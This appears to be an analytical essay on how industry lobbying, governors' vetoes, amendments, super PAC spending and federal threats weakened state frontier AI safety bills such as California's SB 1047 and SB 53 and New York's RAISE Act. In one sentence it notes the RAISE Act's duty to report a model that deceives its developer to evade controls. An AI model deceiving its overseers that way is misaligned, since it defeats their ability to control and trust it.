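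A bigger difficulty in applying Camp and colleagues' results to Kousser's conjecture is that the lobbyists all asked legislators to do something, whether to cosponsor a bill or post a tweet. A legislator who did nothing may have distrusted the lobbyist, or may have been unsure and decided that doing nothing was safer. The second explanation is very close to what Kousser suggested. An unsure legislator would ignore a lobbyist who asked for support but might still listen to one who warned of danger, because heeding the warning means doing nothing, which the legislator was already inclined to do.

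Zelizer gives some support to this explanation, arguing that legislators who dislike risk may delay approving proposals when they lack information. The staffer's briefing raised support for most of the 16 bills by reducing that uncertainty, and it lowered support for the flawed one. But no experiment has compared a lobbyist's warning with the same lobbyist's request for support, so it is still hard to tell whether legislators are wary of lobbyists or wary of acting.

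### How far these bills were from SB 1047

Helping veterans and students is popular, and the main obstacle to the bills in these experiments was usually their cost. Only 6 of the 16 veterans' bills in Zelizer's experiment reached the House floor, and only one of those received any votes against it. Frontier safety bills divide experts, attract national press coverage and threaten some of the richest companies in the world. Legislators probably think harder about such bills and hear from more sources, so any single briefing should matter less, though they also have much more to fear.

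A cosponsorship or tweet is also a weaker commitment than a vote that decides whether a bill becomes law. In principle this makes the results more striking, because a lobbyist who can't persuade a legislator to tweet seems unlikely to win a difficult vote. But lobbyists may put little effort into tweets and save their influence for decisions that matter. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence while members are drafting and amending bills than when trying to win over many legislators near the end.

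The experiments also left out some of the people lobbyists most want to reach. In the Northeast, the college's lobbyist insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders regardless of the lottery result, so the researchers excluded them. The last experiment also excluded key committee leaders. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary members, not to the leaders who have the most say over whether a bill gets a hearing.

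A college's lobbyist with an information sheet is also a poor stand-in for the AI industry. Companies opposing a safety bill can hire several lobbying firms, pay for advertising, threaten to move jobs and fund candidates. None of the four experiments tested such pressure. Evidence that facts from lobbyists don't persuade people has little bearing on an official who rejects a bill because of a threat.

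### An experiment on a safety bill

A better test would use a real frontier safety bill and the warnings its opponents were already making. Suppose a trade association had two objections to the bill, and a lawyer had confirmed that one was sound, like the complaint about SB 1047's unclear shutdown clause, and that the other was wrong, like the founders' claim about jail. The association would send each legislator one of the two objections, chosen at random. If both reduced votes for the bill equally, legislators would seem to be deferring to the association. If only the sound one reduced votes, they would seem to be judging the reasons.

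Nonpartisan staff could then send a randomly chosen half of the legislators a one-page check of the objection they had received. If the page about the false objection won back votes, poor information was part of the reason legislators had opposed the bill. A company that supported the bill could also send its endorsement to a random group, to help separate distrust of industry from reluctance to act. Legislators who distrust all companies would likely ignore both the endorsement and the warnings, while those who are mainly afraid of acting would likely respond more to the warnings than to the endorsement.

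The researchers would also need to ask each legislator privately, before the vote, how much harm they think the bill would do. If a legislator votes no after a warning but their estimate of the harm hasn't changed, they are probably responding to pressure.

The main obstacle to such an experiment is the number of legislators it would need. If about half of them would support the bill anyway, researchers would need about 390 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in votes. That is about 780 in total, more than six times the size of the California legislature. Detecting a 5-point difference, the size of Zelizer's effect, would take more than 3,000 legislators, or about two in five of those in the country. So the experiment would have to run in many states with similar bills. Legislators also talk to one another, so a warning sent to one might reach a colleague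 in the other group, making the effect look smaller than it was.

A survey about a hypothetical bill would be much cheaper, but at Jacobson and colleagues' response rate, asking every state legislator would bring in only about 150 answers.

Some of what Kousser described can't be randomized, because an advertising campaign or a public threat to leave California reaches every legislator at once. Researchers also couldn't run the experiment on governors, since there are only fifty and few of them have a safety bill to decide on in any year.

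## How opposition changes bills through amendment, veto and delay

Industry opponents had more effect on these bills than the final floor votes suggest. SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 all passed by three to one or more, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law with fines a tenth of what their sponsors had proposed and without some of their strongest duties. Sponsors, governors' staff and lobbyists worked out most of those changes in private, and legislators then voted on them in public.

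### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. In their theory, this help is a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence and labor. Legislators care about more issues than they have time to work on. If a group supplies a finished draft, a count of likely votes or a reply to the other side's letter, that issue takes less effort, and the legislator does more work on it. The grant is "matching" because it achieves nothing unless the legislator also puts in effort. That would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which looks wasteful if their job is persuasion.

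The theory can also explain the experiments in which lobbyists' briefings had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues chose the recipients at random, so many of the briefings went to legislators who had no plans to work on the measure and so had no work to subsidize.

A sponsor may know what a bill should achieve but have nobody on staff who can define the theft of an AI model in legal language. Whoever supplies the definition then has some control over what the law covers. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given technical assistance on SB 53. Anthropic also spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, which it eventually endorsed, according to a later Public Press article (2026). Safety groups provide technical help too. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, has a machine learning expert who could explain the bill to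 legislators and reporters.

Opposition is harder to explain this way, because a bill's sponsor is not the opponents' ally. Opponents need a friendly committee chair or governor, and having replacement text ready helps. In New York, California's enacted law provided that text.

### Explaining the SB 1047 veto

Newsom did not adopt the industry's whole case when he vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security risks of AI, a position close to OpenAI's. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He also left out the false claims about jail and guaranteed safety.

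Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection to California's SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also said it ignored how a model was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Both objections are consistent with wanting rules based on risk instead of size, although covering small models would have broadened the bill and exempting harmless uses would have narrowed it.

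A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same feature. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whatever people use the models for. If the size threshold had been the decisive problem in 2024, it should have been a problem in 2025. Newsom could reply that a poorly targeted threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure. That is a fair answer, but it means his real objection was to how much SB 1047 required. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, disputed that it required much, writing in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

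Kousser's explanation was uncertainty, and parts of Newsom's veto message fit it. Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" and pointed to risk studies that federal and state agencies had not finished. An uncertain governor should respond to good independent advice. Newsom's own expert group recommended outside evaluation of developers' models, yet the bill he signed in 2025 required no audits. His office took part in talks before the sponsors dropped the audit requirement, but nobody has said who asked for the change. The lack of audits counts a little against uncertainty as the whole explanation.

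People also disagreed in 2024 about whether a veto was the cautious choice. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

Pressure from industry grew. The Assembly committee listed 19 opponents in June 2024, and by the time of the veto 165 companies and organizations had registered their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. When Newsom signed SB 53, the leading AI companies had not publicly opposed it, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Newsom may have been waiting for the companies' permission, or he may have sincerely disliked heavy liability. His decisions fit both explanations, because a milder bill would satisfy both him and the companies.

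Ambition is the hardest of these explanations to test. Newsom could not run for governor again, and the press often discussed him as a presidential candidate. In January 2026 he called SB 53 "a template for the nation". But ambition alone doesn't predict a veto, because a future candidate needs voters as well as donors, and a survey by TechEquity, an advocacy group, found that 70 percent of Californians supported strong AI laws.

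The published evidence can't separate these accounts, but other evidence might:

| Main cause of the veto | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Staff memos that could not estimate the bill's effects, and a willingness to accept strict duties once independent advisers backed them |
| Industry pressure | A change of position after meetings or threats that brought no new argument, and resistance to duties that companies disliked but that hardly affected innovation |
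| Ambition | Advice about donors, voters or rivals, and different decisions on similar bills depending on the national attention they drew |
| Policy disagreement | The same objection in writing before the lobbying peaked, and again on later bills that no company opposed |

More than one of these explanations could be true. A governor who is unsure of a bill's effects has less reason to resist pressure, and ignoring that pressure is riskier if he also plans to run for president. For now, Newsom's signing of SB 53 makes it unlikely that the size threshold was the deciding factor, but we can't tell from it whether he preferred a lighter law or feared the reaction to a stricter one.

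### SB 53 from the July draft to the final law

Wiener's second bill was already milder than SB 1047 when he rebuilt it in July 2025. It had no shutdown duty and relied mostly on disclosure. *California Privacy and AI Roundup 2025* (2025), a summary by the law firm Manatt, calls the bill a "mulligan", a golf term for a second try.

The bill was strongest that month, when the Assembly sent it to its Appropriations Committee along with 260 others. Twice a year this committee decides in secret which bills will go to the floor and which it will hold indefinitely. SB 53 came out on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it. A further set of amendments on 5 September made dozens of changes. The Assembly passed the result on 12 September by 57 to 7, and the Senate did so the next day by 29 to 8. Between the July draft and the final vote, the bill changed in these ways:

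- **Audits.** The sponsors deleted the duty to have outside auditors check a developer's safety plans and practices.
- **Fines.** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protection shrank to employees in critical safety roles, and contractors lost it.
- **Incident reports.** Developers originally had to report the theft or unauthorized alteration of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, if it could create a safety risk. In the final text they have to report it only if it leads to death or injury.
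- **Coverage.** The summer version had no dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an analysis by a government relations firm. The final law puts its main duties on developers above the revenue threshold.

The change to incident reports probably matters most for safety. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that someone with full control of stolen weights can train away the model's safeguards. The best time for the state to hear about a theft is before anyone has used the model to hurt people.

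At least one amendment made the bill broader. The July draft defined a catastrophe as an event that killed or injured 100 people, and the September text lowered the figure to 50. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing where the 100 came from and said it seemed like a lot, an objection that legislators could judge without any knowledge of AI.

It is not clear who asked for most of the other edits. Mebust said the edits followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they couldn't answer questions about individual edits. Legislative officials refused to release documents, and the state's open records law exempts lawmakers' correspondence.

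On 11 September, Diane Dixon, a Republican lawmaker from Newport Beach, asked Wiener how legislators could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Kousser thought a similar question had troubled people in Sacramento a year earlier. Wiener answered that a disaster would stifle innovation more than the bill, which he called "very light touch". Nobody had answered the question with new evidence about investment or research, but the sponsors had made the bill so mild that legislators could vote for it without knowing the answer.

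### What changed in the RAISE Act after it passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but the Senate didn't deliver it to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States' timeline. During those six months, opponents paid for advertisements, text messages and a super PAC campaign against one of the bill's sponsors. Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it on 19 December after the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, agreed to a chapter amendment.

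Hochul complained in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreed amendment repealed the article that the legislature had passed and replaced it with another, although Hochul's memo described the changes as clarifications.

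The table compares the June bill with the enacted amendment. Details of the June bill come from the New York State Senate's printed version and the San Francisco Public Press's description, and those of the amendment come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Anyone training a model with over 10^26 operations, but with the main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
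| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
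| Redacted parts of safety plans | Open to the Attorney General and homeland security officials | Kept by the developer for five years, with no stated right of inspection |
| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a new office that can write rules |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

According to MultiState, earlier drafts also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither. The new coverage rule helps well-funded young companies, because a developer that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue can train a frontier model without counting as a "large" developer. It still has to report incidents, but the clause on fines for failing to report names only large developers.

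The San Francisco Public Press called the amendment a move to "gut and rewrite" the law. It compared the texts and found that the provisions taken from SB 53 match California's wording by about 95 percent, and that the rule on incidents was changed by copying just 12 lines. It also reported that 73 of the 79 letters the legislature had received on the original bill were in favor, and that polls put public support at 84 percent.

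The enacted text supports most of this account, with some exceptions. The Public Press wrote that companies would have to report an incident only if it led to deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. But even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. So the law still provides some early warning, though not about stolen weights.

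The sponsors defended the deal by comparing it with California's law instead of their own bill. In their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they cited the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days, and $3 million fines for repeat violations. They also praised the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developer fees will fund. The enacted text contains all of these. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might recover some of what the sponsors gave up without needing another vote of the legislature. But a future governor who disliked the law could leave that power unused.

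Gounardes was more frank in January 2026, when he told the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incident reports. The sponsors had argued against this but failed to persuade her staff. He said he was happy with the outcome but planned to try to fix the incident reporting part later.

### Illinois and the case for matching state laws

One argument for the rewrite was that a developer selling the same model in every state would rather follow one set of rules, and that differences in wording can take up lawyers' time without making anyone safer. MultiState (2025) suggested that aligned laws might also stand up better to challenges based on federal preemption. Matching laws also weaken the complaint, often made by opponents of state regulation, that it creates a patchwork.

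OpenAI said in 2024 that these risks were a federal matter, but in April 2026 its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could set "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. Lawmakers there estimated that California, New York and Illinois together have about 40 percent of the country's AI market and about 20 percent of its people.

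Illinois copied much of the other states' text and then added the audits that California had dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Dougherty writes that New York requires a single audit, but the law the state enacted contains no audit requirement.

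TechNet, a trade group, objected in committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Auditing frontier AI is a young field, but the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own published plan, which is far easier than judging whether a model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a developer could pass its audit by following an inadequate plan.

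The two developers may therefore have given up fairly little by supporting SB 315. They already had to comply with California's law, and according to the findings in New York's law, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. Their support is still informative because they could have held out for a more favorable bill. A competing bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety documents. SB 315 does not change liability under other laws.

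When states copy one another's bills, they also copy mistakes and concessions. Illinois uses the same definition of a reportable theft of model weights as New York, so an edit made in California in September 2025 now limits early warnings in three states. Stricter terms can also spread, as when Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum fine instead of California's weaker terms. This gives some support to the sponsors' view that their compromise was worthwhile.

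### Two years of delay in Colorado

Opponents can gain a delay even after a bill becomes law, as they did in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care, so it is not a safety bill in the sense used here. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. After attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 session, legislators postponed its effective date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

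On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. Critics had complained about the law's broad scope, its burden on Colorado businesses and uncertainty over how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes, and also mentions pressure from the Trump administration.

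Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the new law drops the old one's impact assessments and risk-management programs. It also ends joint and several liability, under which a victim could collect the full damages from any one company at fault, so each company now answers for its own share. Consumers keep rights to notice and transparency when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

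Legislators can have good reasons to postpone a law, especially if regulators haven't written the rules or businesses can't tell what they have to do. But a postponed law produces no evidence of its effects. If Colorado's law had applied for even a year, legislators would know what an impact assessment costs and whether any company had left the state because of the law. In 2026 they were still relying on predictions, much as they had in 2024, and opponents had gained two more years to organize. A legislature that is unsure about one duty could start the rest on time, or apply the disputed duty to a few of the largest companies first and publish what it cost them.

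The RAISE Act's start date was also delayed, from March 2026 to January 2027. Until the act takes effect, legislators elsewhere can learn from California's experience but not from New York's.

### Corrected errors and concessions

Some amendments correct errors so that a bill does what its supporters intended, while others concede something its supporters still want. The two kinds look the same in a list of amendments, and sponsors have a motive to describe concessions as improvements. The clarified shutdown clause in SB 1047 was a correction, because Wiener had said all along that the duty covered only models within the developer's control.

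One way to judge whether a stated objection explains an amendment is to work out the smallest edit that would answer the objection and compare it with the edit the legislature adopted. Hochul's complaint about specificity explains some of the changes to the RAISE Act. The final act lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, which gives companies a clearer idea of what to write. The ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable" risk was also vague, but legislators could have defined the term instead of deleting the ban. The $10 million fine was already specific, so the complaint doesn't explain why it was changed.

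The rule on stolen weights fails more clearly. Legislators could have limited the reporting duty to the theft of a working copy of a frontier model, which would have met any reasonable worry companies had about reporting every minor break-in. Instead, they excused developers from reporting even such a theft until somebody is hurt. Gounardes's communications director said the senator had written the original clause to close this loophole, which he had seen in California's bill.

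Legislators can meet some of the industry's requests with little harm to the public. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws adopt a limited version of this idea by letting a developer report incidents under a federal standard if the state has found it equivalent or stricter. New York also requires the developer to send the state copies, so companies avoid duplicate work and the state still gets the information. Illinois doesn't require copies and could miss some reports, but it accepts only standards that also require equivalent audits.

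We can know that a change was a concession without knowing why a lawmaker accepted it. A sponsor who has been persuaded should be able to defend the change on its merits and shouldn't want to reverse it. Gounardes promised to try again on incident reports, and he mocked messages claiming that the RAISE Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". He plainly didn't believe the warnings, and he conceded because he was outbargained rather than because he lacked expertise.

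The threat of a veto can lead sponsors to accept a weaker version of a popular bill. Suppose they value their original text at 10, California's text at 4 and no law at 0. If they believe the governor will veto anything much stronger than California's text, they should accept a deal worth 5, even if every expert prefers their original bill. Public support helps them only if the governor expects to lose votes at the next election for vetoing the bill.

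The sponsors' position improved briefly after Hochul signed the original bill, because it would have remained law if the legislature had refused to pass the chapter amendment. But the sponsors would have broken their word to a governor whose signature they needed on other bills. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, eight days after the original law was due to take effect, so New York seems to have had the stronger law in force for about a week.

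We can't tell whether Wiener was persuaded or was bargaining, because neither he nor his staff has explained the edits. Hochul's case is different because she was the one making demands. The industry may have persuaded her that the bill was vague or that matching laws were better, or she may have wanted to avoid a fight with wealthy opponents in an election year. The sponsors could have helped to distinguish these motives by offering to adopt California's more detailed list of duties while keeping their own fines and their rule on stolen weights. A governor worried only about vagueness could have accepted that offer.

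## Campaign money, federal threats and bills that are never introduced

Governor Hochul may have demanded changes to the RAISE Act partly to avoid a fight with wealthy opponents. A legislator can avoid the same fight by never introducing a bill. Even a legislator who finds the industry's warnings unconvincing might decide that a bill that may not pass isn't worth risking a well-funded election opponent or a federal lawsuit against the state.

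This kind of chilling effect on regulation differs from what Kousser described, where officials couldn't tell whether a bill would harm the public. A legislator who fears retaliation may be quite sure that a bill wouldn't harm the public, so an independent expert would be no help.

### How a modest sum can deter many legislators

Suppose 100 legislators are thinking of sponsoring safety bills, and an industry group can afford to campaign hard against five of them. If all 100 go ahead, each has a 5 percent chance of becoming a target. If 90 drop out, the chance for each of the other ten rises to 50 percent. Every legislator who drops out makes sponsorship riskier for the rest, so the group may keep many bills from being introduced while spending very little.

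For the same reason, legislators' reluctance to introduce bills can fade quickly. Each has less to fear once they expect many colleagues to go ahead. The group therefore has a reason to make an example of someone early, while there are few sponsors.

### Looking for bills that nobody wrote

Nobody keeps a list of the bills that legislators considered and gave up, so any evidence that they were deterred has to be indirect. Stalled bills are one possible sign, but most bills fail for ordinary reasons. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* cites a finding by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, that 9.5 percent of the 2025 bills affecting private companies' AI passed. That rate is weak evidence of industry pressure without a figure for similar bills that no industry fought.

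A bill that comes back narrower is better evidence, because the earlier version shows what the sponsor wanted. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, tried twice to pass a broad AI law. In May 2025 he removed its rules on algorithmic discrimination, and that November he planned to bring them back mainly for employment decisions. He told Pluribus News that those protections were "the ones that we can get now". In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione rewrote a discrimination bill after business groups and free-market advocates objected, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*. Both sponsors settled for less than they first proposed, though neither bill was a frontier safety bill.

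The Texas rewrite and Maroney's first retreat came months before the industry's main super PAC existed and before President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, so neither the super PAC nor the order can have caused them. Craig Albright, who lobbies for a software trade group, said at the time that officials feared moving too fast would hurt them economically. That explanation is closer to Kousser's account of uncertain officials than to fear of retaliation.

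Lawmakers' own statements are also somewhat unreliable. A legislator who backed down is unlikely to admit being scared, and one who carried on has an incentive to sound brave. The number of bills is no better a measure of how political pressure affected legislators, because it rose in 2025 even as sponsors were narrowing their proposals.

Comparing bills and legislators would be more informative. The industry fights frontier safety bills much harder than bans on sexual deepfakes, for example. If threats of campaign spending work, state legislators who plan to run for Congress should have become less likely to sponsor safety bills once the threats began, but no less likely to sponsor deepfake bills. Legislators who are about to retire should show no such change. Researchers could also look at abandoned requests to the lawyers who draft bills for legislators, if a state were willing to release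 them, since these are about the closest thing to a record of bills that were never introduced.

### The money on both sides

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

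Leading the Future had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025, nearly all of it from two sources, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, credited equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million between them in February 2026. By early December the network had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on candidates' races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

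In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the main committee's filings to the end of March show $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The affiliates include a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, which may account for some of the difference. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill would have heard the higher figure, and the force of the threat depends on how much legislators believe the network can spend.

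Meta's money matters more directly to state legislators. Meta lists four political organizations through which it supports state candidates who share its policy priorities. It launched one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, to fight state bills it saw as onerous, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into that committee and another for California, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of independent spending by Meta as of 22 June, but it draws on federal filings and may have missed spending that Meta's committees reported only to the states.

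Supporters of regulation built their own network, Public First, which also has an arm for each party. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes Anthropic as its chief funder. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the company's gifts to Public First's affiliated nonprofit at $40 million. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Critics say the policies Anthropic favors would help its business.

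By Gage's tally, super PACs that wanted tighter AI rules had spent $44.4 million on federal races by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million for those on the industry's side. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who care more about who controls AI than about catastrophes. It also exceeds Citation Needed's later, higher figure for Leading the Future. A bill's sponsor who faced well-funded opposition could therefore also hope for well-funded support, at least in federal elections.

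### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision, Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had led the bill to passage and was running for Congress. The super PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" and warned that they would "aggressively oppose" other policymakers who did the same. Bores replied that he wouldn't be intimidated.

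The race was the Democratic primary to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, in New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was very likely to take the seat. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, but Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for the two networks' combined spending on Bores implies about $13 million in support.

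Bores lost on 23 June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. In his concession speech, quoted in WDBO's *A Kennedy scion loses in a crowded New York City congressional primary* (2026), Bores said that "a handful of oligarchs" had tried to make an example of the race.

Bores, the first legislator Leading the Future singled out for a safety bill, lost, but it's hard to attribute his loss to the money spent against him. His supporters outspent his opponents, and Lasher had worked for Nadler and had long government experience. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was also running. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry doesn't seem to have gained a friendlier member of Congress for its $8.2 million. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who favored AI safety rules as "far from silenced" by that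 day's primaries.

The result might still have frightened other legislators. A state senator considering a bill like the RAISE Act could reasonably notice that the act's sponsor had been attacked for months and then lost, without working out why he lost. Bores thought the campaign against him had backfired, and told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

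Leading the Future did not follow up on its warning in the same way. According to Citation Needed, the network spent $8.2 million opposing federal candidates over the election cycle, so nearly all of that money went against Bores. It spent nothing significant against Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won his race for Congress in November with Public First's support. His candidacy weakens the argument that the network had no need to attack anyone else because it had scared off the other sponsors. The network may have thought Wiener impossible to beat in San Francisco, in which case other legislators in safe seats could conclude that they had less to fear.

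A super PAC can punish a candidate by supporting an opponent. In Utah, Leading the Future backed a sitting state senator against Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had proposed an AI safety and child-protection bill, but Fiefia won.

An argument about AI policy may do little to protect a candidate from such a campaign, because the ads don't have to be about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

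### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Leading the Future had mostly backed candidates in safe seats. In the general election it spent the most, about $5 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and Graham lost.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer, Hashim (2026) describes South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered. Gage counts three and says it lost all of them. Hashim writes that the safety groups "won big", and expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less. He thinks a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027, though it would need the president's signature.

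A candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than which AI network paid for the ads, so Public First's results don't look like a victory for AI safety as such. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage reports that the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The Republicans backed by Leading the Future also lost the competitive races.

Super PACs can also make themselves look more dangerous than they are by choosing easy races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White attributes much of these groups' influence in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them, and legislators who judged the danger by the 92 percent figure would be more afraid than they needed to be.

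The industry's support became a burden for some candidates. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), a report by a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, found 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding those companies accountable. One advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for being supported by an AI super PAC. Buckhout lost, but so did many other Republicans.

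Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores, and says it is preparing for 2028. But Stan reports that in October even Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Threats from Washington

Federal officials can also discourage state AI bills by threatening to override them, since a legislator may not want to spend a year on a law that Congress seems likely to block. In May 2025 a House committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate left a five-year version out of Trump's tax bill on 1 July. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). A later attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill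 also failed.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to oppose "excessive State regulation" of AI, with the threat of lawsuits and cuts to federal funding. Unlike a hostile super PAC, a funding cut could hurt schools or broadband projects across the state, and colleagues who had nothing to do with the bill might blame its sponsor.

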